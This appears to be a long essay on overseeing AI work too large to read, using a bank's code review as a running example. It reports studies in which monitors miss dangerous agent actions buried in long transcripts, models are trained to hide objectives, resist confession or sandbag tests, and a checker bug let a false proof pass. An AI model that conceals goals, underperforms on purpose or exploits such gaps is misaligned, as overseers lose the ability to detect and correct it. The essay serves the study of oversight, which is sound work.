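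*WitnessGym* (2026) comes closer to isolating length, measured by how much program execution an agent must follow. Agents write a test that exposes a bug in a program. For this analysis, the researchers used a single type of bug, a reversed condition, and kept the same mix of other alterations at each of four lengths. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases at the shortest length and 52% at the longest. OpenHands with Devstral-2-123B fell from 44% to 20%. With 100 cases at each length, chance is unlikely to explain these drops, though the cases themselves still differ between lengths.

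*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Martin and Roger took records of a coding agent doing something dangerous and added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before them, keeping the dangerous action and the monitor's instructions the same. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often in the longer records. In a related test, the action was hardest to detect in the middle of a record, where one model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases.

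Martin and Roger kept false alarms below 2% on clean records but did not measure the rate precisely, so they could have missed a small increase as records grew longer. They also tested only actions confined to one short stretch of the record, and they expect actions spread across many steps to be harder still to detect. Running the monitor at several points during the session recovered some of the lost accuracy, as did inserting regular reminders to look for danger, though the reminders failed on the subtler actions.

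An average curve can hide how individual monitors perform. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), seven models checked records that ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Their average accuracy declined smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern. Two that were nearly perfect on short records did little better than chance on long ones, and their short-record scores gave no sign of this. In a condition where a single record couldn't reveal the answer, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, so a flat curve is encouraging only if accuracy is high on short records.

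A stable average can also conceal changes in individual verdicts. The subtitle of *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) indicates that irrelevant context can flip predictions without changing the average. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 leaks in small programs and 90 of 100 in large ones, the ten they miss could still be different leaks. Experimenters can detect this only by planting the same leaks in programs of both sizes.

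The way an overseer reads can matter more than length. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) compared ways to answer questions about long documents. A model given the whole file at once was 42.6 percentage points less accurate on documents of 125–150 pages than on those of 50–75 pages, mostly because the longer files exceeded the provider's size limit and scored zero. Searching for relevant pages, or letting an agent look things up, kept accuracy within about 5 points across all lengths. The agent was also more accurate overall while reading less than half as much. However, *XL-DocBench* (2026) found that agents gain from a short, focused input only when their search finds every page they need. The bank should therefore treat its accuracy curve as describing the whole procedure, including the search tools, and measure it again if any part changes.

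### An experiment from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lines

None of these studies follows the same flaw through several program sizes, up to a million lines of code, with a prediction made in advance. An experiment that did so could start with working programs of about 1,000 lines, half of them with a planted leak. The experimenters would build each one into programs of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 lines, and confirm at every size that a hidden test still detects the leak and the ordinary tests still pass. The added code has to be real and connected to the rest, or a search tool could discard whatever the program never uses. Each reviewer should see a given leak at only one size, with different groups covering the other sizes.

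The difficulty of the leak itself has to stay constant as the object grows, which is hard to arrange. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on code by AI agents and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change under review. The odds of a comment doing so rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the trend held over a thousandfold increase, the share would rise from 6.5% to about 15%. Reviewers of large programs may therefore need to know more about distant code even when the change in front of them looks the same.

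The experimenters can check whether the leaks themselves are harder to recognise in larger programs by showing a separate group only the 40 or so lines that reveal the leak, with any definitions they need. If that group recognises the leak equally often at every program size, any extra misses in the main experiment come from difficulty finding the lines or from distraction. A second series could use leaks that depend on two functions and move those functions further apart as the program grows. Leaks that only a large program can contain still need a separate test.

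Predicting the largest result in advance is useful because different explanations can agree at small sizes. The table shows how often a reviewer would accept a leaky program under three assumptions about her hour, with 50 lines per function.

| Lines | She reads 72 functions at random and recognises any leak | The AI hides the leak in a function of a kind she always misjudges, 1 in 10,000 | A critic always finds the leak and she confirms it 99% of the time |
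|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 86% | 1% |

At 1,000 lines, random reading looks best, and the only method that works at a million lines looks worst. Suppose the reviewers miss 2% of leaks at 10,000 lines and 18% at 100,000. Extending the trend by another 16 points gives 34% at a million lines, while the explanation in the middle column predicts 86%. If the experimenters record both predictions before the last stage, they can use the result to test them. If they choose a curve afterwards, they can fit almost any kind of curve to four points.

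Tests should include the largest objects, even though they are awkward to handle, because those are the ones for which people need indirect oversight. Wang, Wen and colleagues dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters from their study, reasoning that nobody reads records that long in one pass. That was sensible for a study that needed full readings, but it left out the kind of object that indirect oversight is meant for.

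For the last stage, at a million lines, the bank would also need about 800 leaky programs to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 2% with the usual margins for error. Reviewing them would take about 800 hours, and the bank would need sound programs as well. It could plant many different leaks, one at a time, in a few large programs instead of building hundreds. But results from the same program tend to be correlated, so it would then need more than 800 reviews.

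## Neural networks with planted properties

The AI that wrote the bank's program is a neural network, so it is opaque. Suppose the bank wants to know whether this AI tends to leave leaks in the code it writes. Even if the developer handed over every weight (the numbers that training adjusts), the bank's reviewers would learn almost nothing from them.

### Why the weights explain so little

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano imagines giving GPT-5.6 a batch of randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the network works. People can inspect every multiplication and addition, but they don't know why those steps lead to right answers, so they can't tell which changes in the problems would make the network fail.

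Even small neural networks can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One of them, with 432 weights, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to make a good estimate of how often the network is right. The largest network they think they more or less understand has 32 weights.

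Splitting a text into parts works because a sentence or a function means much the same alone as it does in context. A neuron's effect depends on all the neurons that use its output, so it has no such meaning alone. ARC points out that studying a network one neuron at a time would never reveal deception, because deception comes from the way neurons interact. A safe split would need parts that are harmless both individually and in combination. Some of the bank's leaks similarly depended on two distant functions, but the reviewer could at least say what each function was for.

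Single neurons may be more readable than most researchers thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

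### How an audit works

Experimenters can't find the right verdict on an opaque object by reading it more carefully, so they plant the answer themselves. One team trains an ordinary model to have a hidden property, confirms that the property shows up when it should, and often trains the model not to admit to it. Auditors who know nothing about this training then get a fixed amount of time and a fixed level of access. They might only be able to chat with the model, or they might also be able to look at its internal activity or train it further. They write down what they think is hidden, and somebody compares their answer with the planted property.

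Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an influential audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Another technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

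This result shows that people can find a concealed objective. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of access they need, because four teams will also differ in skill and luck, and no team can audit the same model again once it knows the answer. The game included no models without a concealed objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included models that did not sandbag and gave the auditors more access partway through. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but could have harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives, intended to mislead the auditors.

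In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that work on a network's internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the missed sandbagger's score, and the auditors identified it. But the same training improved some of the innocent models, and the auditors' final score was two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would have got right on average.

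The auditors also had more time in the second phase, so the change from one to two doesn't measure the value of access. The sharp rise is better evidence, since the auditors couldn't have seen it without permission to train the model. An auditor who can only chat and an auditor who can train the model are in effect different overseers, and the bank should specify which one its claim is about. To compare them properly, the bank would need several teams at each level of access, all with the same time and models.

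The sandbagging models were easier to repair than to identify. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model to full performance, so a developer could train all five models this way without knowing which ones were sandbagging. This only works on tasks where a correct answer is available. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to repair than one that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

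### Fifty-six models and one investigator

An AI investigator can repeat an audit any number of times, because it starts each run with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The weaker method only showed the models good examples of concealment, while the stronger one also penalised confessions.

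The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each figure below comes from 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
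| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, in batches | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. The investigator never tried plain text in two thirds of the runs where it could have used it.

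A model's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger. With the best tool, the investigator found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on the document-trained models. Its overall success rate with that tool was 58%, so it must have succeeded in about 31% of runs on the others.

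Tools that use the network's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An experiment that varies access should therefore also record whether the investigator followed up the right evidence.

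These success rates also come from a lenient test. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them every time and score 71% without examining any model. The list is now public, so later investigators may have seen it in training. And since every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

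### Are planted properties too easy to find?

One of the 14 planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users had in its training conversations. The tool had picked up traces of the planting, which might be absent from a model that developed the same habit in ordinary training.

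*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with 33 planted models from four families. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after the planting, on text unrelated to the planted property. An AI investigator could often work out from the difference alone what the extra training was about. The researchers concluded that such traces are artificially strong, and recommended mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

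In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by planting each of three harmless quirks in different ways. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, one model might be easier to audit simply because its quirk was stronger.

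In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the data that the original developers had used for one stage of training, so the model learned it along with everything else. In another, they trained a model to imitate the answers of a different model that already had the quirk. The auditing tool in the table below is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity.

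| How the model got its quirk | Audits that identified it |
|---|---|
| Average over all seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| As part of the original training data | 10.8% |
| By imitating a model with the quirk, on average | 16.3% |
| By imitating a model that learned it from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

So the objection is largely right, at least for this tool. Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of related and unrelated data, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. All the models were small, with about a billion weights, and Szablewski and colleagues altered only one stage of the original training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

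Their best results also depended on having a copy of the model from before the planting. The bank is unlikely to have one, because if its AI picked up a bad habit gradually during training, there may be no clean earlier version to compare it with.

Planted properties can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might show signs of it in its written reasoning. We therefore don't know how much, or even in which direction, to adjust a detection rate measured on planted properties to estimate the rate for natural ones.

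Another response is to look for properties that no researcher planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its detector to released models and reported a sign of censorship in some of them, though the sign was modest for censored topics. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out hidden behaviours by retraining a small part of the network, without prior knowledge of what triggers them. This could help find behaviours nobody thought to look for, but so far it has worked only in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other auditing methods.

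A planted property, like any proxy failure, only has to be at least as hard to find as the real one for a clean result to be reassuring. The bank can't prove that its planted leaking habit is that hard to find, but it can plant the same habit in several ways, including by imitation, and judge its auditors by their lowest detection rate across these versions.

### Estimates that don't rely on samples

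All these audits rely on samples of the network's behaviour, which ARC refuses to trust. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 combinations that somebody tries. A sampler would conclude that its average output is close to 1. If ARC's kind of estimator starts from a rough calculation that the average is 0, and knows nothing else about the structure, it has to answer

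> 100 / 2¹⁰⁰

which is practically 0. It counts the outputs it has seen and assumes nothing about the rest. To answer 1, it needs a reason drawn from the network's weights. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it is sensible for one that may have learned to behave well whenever somebody is checking.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. In an example from *competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then

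> 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, while someone who doesn't would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe once. By comparison, the bank's 3,000 clean reviews could rule out only failure rates above 0.1%.

ARC has a complete explanation of this kind for a network with ten weights, which picks the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The network's preference between them is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two they ought to be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network therefore errs only when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens with probability

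> 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to find it. But checking every region is infeasible for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

ARC has a method that avoids this for wide networks with random weights. The method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages, the correlations between neurons, and a limited number of further terms for how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. On networks four layers deep and 256 neurons wide, the best versions had between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computing.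 The method could also estimate the probability of events that occur about 2 times in a million to within 30%, using no more computing than about 5,700 samples would take. That many samples would almost certainly not include any such event.

The advantage shrinks with depth, and at eight layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. More importantly, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no learned behavior to find. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary methods, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is now offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate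 goal and "remarkably hard". ARC says that matching the accuracy of sampling on the 432-weight network would already be a major breakthrough.

If the work succeeds, *competing with sampling* expects the explanation to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible, with an algorithm that turns it into an estimate. The bank would have to trust that algorithm, but could test it on planted properties. Suppose experimenters plant a leak that appears only when a request contains a certain code, which happens once in ten million requests. Auditors who try 5,000 requests have a 99.95% chance of never seeing it. An algorithm that estimated the leak rate at about one in ten million, and at zero for a copy without the leak, would have done something that practical sampling could not.

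As with the proofs about debate, somebody would still have to define a leak precisely. If the network can fool the resulting check, the estimate will be too low. ARC hopes eventually to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but it has not yet formulated this as a precise mathematical conjecture.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. There is also a known obstacle to working from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond what the program does, and the same should be possible for a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each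 structure as it forms. If that is necessary, the bank couldn't commission an explanation after buying its AI, and the developer would have to produce it during training.

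## Machine-checked proofs and large code rewrites in practice

Mathematicians have already accepted a formal text too long for anyone to read, because a program checked it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At a line per second, the bank's reviewer would need about 4,700 hours to skim it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct one day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

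Human referees have done much worse with long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that after four years a panel of twelve referees said only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then led a project that checked the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

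### A small program that checks every step

Lean's large outer layer translates what an author writes, including shortcuts, into a minimal formal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks the translation. Suppose one step derives C from "A implies C" and "A". The kernel accepts the step only if earlier steps established both in exactly that form. The judge in cross-examination checked one step this way, but the kernel checks every step and needs no opponent to point to the error.

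Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 61.6 gigabytes in the minimal language. The fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it on a large computer. The checker inspects every step, so it can catch a single bad step among millions as easily as a widespread fault.

The kernel's check also doesn't depend on the author's honesty. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), rejects making Lean safer by restricting what authors can write in the outer layer. A hostile author could bypass that layer and send a bad step directly to the kernel, so the kernel itself has to reject it. Confident language and irrelevant facts, which swayed the judges of debates, don't affect the check.

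### What people still had to inspect

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's formalisation project, listed four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault in Lean. The post appeared a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four.

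Only the first question needs mathematical judgement. The statement fits on one line of Lean, and in ordinary notation it reads:

> for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

A person can read that line, but its meaning depends on how ζ is defined. If a library defined ζ so that it never equalled zero, the statement would be trivially true, and a proof of a few lines would pass every checker. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where specialists had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the statement more than a year before anyone had a proof, so the proof's author could not have chosen a convenient one. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, which would have been hard with badly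 wrong definitions.

Some mistakes in a formal statement get noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* omits one extension of the hypothesis for a similar reason. Mathlib's current definition would give the function involved zeros that it doesn't have. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

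Statements can also be too long to read carefully. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable if the concern is honest mistakes, since a garbled statement would probably be false and so impossible to prove, but the proof is poor evidence if the author wanted a statement that was easy to prove.

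A valid proof may also establish less than its readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, makes a more serious complaint about OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. It argues that OpenAI's Lean code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. No kernel can settle that dispute, because it is about what the problem requires.

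The other checks are mechanical but still necessary. Lean lets an author assume a statement as an axiom, so an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis and then prove it in one line. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An author could also redefine a familiar term so that a theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something else. To rule this out, the communities wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

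### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. The "disproof" also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. De Moura reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a minimal example.

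An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a real proof or a fault in the checker, whichever is easier. Using several checkers helps only if no single submission can exploit faults in all of them, and Kumar's example shows that two are not always enough. Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche's rules can't lead it to accept a contradiction (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It doesn't cover faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the developers also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler.

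Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did Lean's own kernel and several others. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained no code for them to run, so hidden instructions in Alpöge's files couldn't interfere. Some older copies of con-leche gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof, but this kind of failure doesn't let a false proof through.

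Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent built on the same family of models that found the proof. This possible weakness matters little here because dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and Rubinstein published his scripts so anyone can repeat his checks. A bank that had an AI both write a program and run the only tests on it would have no such protection.

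### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems, and all six checkers he used accepted it. The checkers needed only the new proof and the unchanged theorem statements, so nobody had to compare the new proof with the earlier 17 million lines to see whether anything was missing.

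A person reading one line per second could skim the shorter version in 21 hours, but would be far from understanding it. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. Version 2 of the guide, from 22 November, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proves none of them outright.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct. The first objection is fair, and the Fields medallist James Maynard also notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands the proof yet. As for the second, human refereeing has never provided full certainty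 either. The Lean communities certified the proof a few hours after the association published its statement, and the evidence for the proof's correctness is now far stronger than twelve referees could provide.

### How the proof meets the four demands

The Lean case is strongest on adversarial authors and size. Lean's developers attack their own checker, and in the summer of 2026 a researcher at OpenAI helped them find more faults in the kernel with an AI specialised in security. According to de Moura, nanoda would have caught all of these faults. Longer proofs take more time to check, but the checker isn't subject to fatigue or lapses of attention.

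Computing power limits how large a proof can be checked. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One existing project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't work for the proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

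Fewer known answers are available for testing the checkers. Nobody had an independent verdict on the Riemann hypothesis, so trust in the checkers has to come from their design and their record on other proofs. Their verdicts also can't be compared with those of a full-access human overseer, because no human could inspect the whole proof. The kernel has full access, and people need only judge the statement, the axioms and the checker.

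A bank could in principle demand the same for software by accepting a program only with a machine-checked proof that it doesn't leak. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so only critical areas such as cryptography could justify the expense. AI is surely making such proofs cheaper, but the bank would still need a definition of a leak that covers cases like the two extra columns in a supplier's report.

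### Rewriting a program that already works

Sometimes a bank doesn't have to write down what a new program should do, because an older program already does it. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, and the port of roughly 535,000 lines took 11 days. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of that work.

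These figures measure size and speed, so the bank can use them to put an upper limit on how much people read, but not to infer an error rate. Skimming 535,000 lines at one line per second takes 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day for 11 days. An engineer who spent 600 working hours just reading GitHub's 800,000 lines would have 2.7 seconds for each. One person can't review a program closely at that speed, so confidence in such a rewrite has to come mostly from tests, comparison with the old program, or other reviewers, human or AI.

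Testing new software requires someone to decide the right output for every test. A bank that rewrites its payment software can instead run the same payments through the old and new programs and compare the results. It can do this with ten million past payments overnight. If the results all agree, the bank can be 95% confident that the programs differ on at most about 3 in 10 million payments of the same kind, which is a much tighter limit than it could get from all the human reviews it could afford.

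The old program, however, provides only partial ground truth. A sample of ten million matching payments can still miss a rare fault that an attacker could trigger at will. Comparing results also misses anything else the new program does, such as sending a copy of each payment elsewhere. And if the old program leaks, a faithful copy leaks too and still passes the comparison.

Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* reports that in 2026 Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used AI to split up some hard-to-read functions in one of its libraries so that he could follow a bug report. He then ran the code through a set of tests, which confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more. All of them dated from the library's first version in 2013. A test that only compared the new code with the old would have passed those bugs as correct behaviour.

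Knowing what a program should do makes faults much easier to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs in older versions of widely used programs. Claude Mythos 5 saw only the faulty version of each program and had to supply an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Reviewing the code as an agent, it found 11 of the bugs, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. A method that fed the program many generated inputs found none without the rule and one with it, so automatic comparison may well miss faults that a reviewer with a clear rule would catch.

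The model may have recalled some of the bugs from training, since later models could recall most of those disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without the rule, but only 5 of the 9 that no model had recognised. The bank should expect the second rate, if either, on private code that no model has seen in training.

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tested. When Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust, they also proved that the translation follows the original's checking algorithm. The original program served as the statement of what to prove, which avoided much of the difficulty of writing one. This approach carries over any faults in the original, but de Moura and colleagues had a separate proof that the original was sound. However, con-leche is smaller than a payments system and has a more exact purpose.

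### What success in practice can establish

Once a rewritten program is in daily use, it meets conditions that no experimenter would think to plant. Customers send strange inputs, other systems fail, and attackers look for ways in. Nobody designed the false Collatz proof as a test either, but it showed that one submission could get past two independent checkers. Real projects also test oversight at full scale, while most oversight experiments use programs or stories that a person can read in an afternoon.

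Such evidence accumulates slowly. OpenNET's *Анализ исправления ошибок в ядре Linux* summarises an analysis of 125,000 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Half of the bugs had gone unfixed for more than eight months, and 13.5% for more than five years. Bugs that depend on the exact timing of events went unfixed for 5.1 years on average. These figures understate the delays because they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. If faults in a rewritten program surfaced at the same pace, fewer than half of those that would ever be found would appear in the first five months.

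The number of known bugs can be a poor guide to the total. Help Net Security reports that the researchers' runs found 316 other bugs in the same old versions that contained the 21 known ones. A language model confirmed these, so some may be mistaken, but 189 had already been fixed or were known to the programs' maintainers. An experimenter who scored reviewers only on the original 21 would have missed most of the bugs.

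The bank can estimate how many faults remain by having two teams search separately. If the first team finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 12 on both lists, the second team has found 30% of the first team's faults. If it has also found 30% of all faults, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain. The calculation assumes each team is equally likely to find any fault. Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same faults, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

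Real projects rarely have a comparison group either. Nobody hired a second team to port Bun by hand at the same time, so no one can tell whether the AI introduced more faults than programmers would have. Experimenters can give an AI and programmers the same task and plant the same flaws, but they have to use smaller programs and flaws they thought of themselves.

Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. Suppose 100 companies each use AI to rewrite a large program, and half of them succeed. If nine in ten of the successful companies write about it but only one in ten of the others do, readers will see 45 successes and 5 failures, and may conclude that such projects succeed 90% of the time.

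This bias hardly affects the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone with a large enough computer can check it, however many earlier attempts failed. Outsiders can't check a successful rewrite in a comparable way unless its developers publish the old program, the new one and the tests, so that others can look for differences the developers missed.
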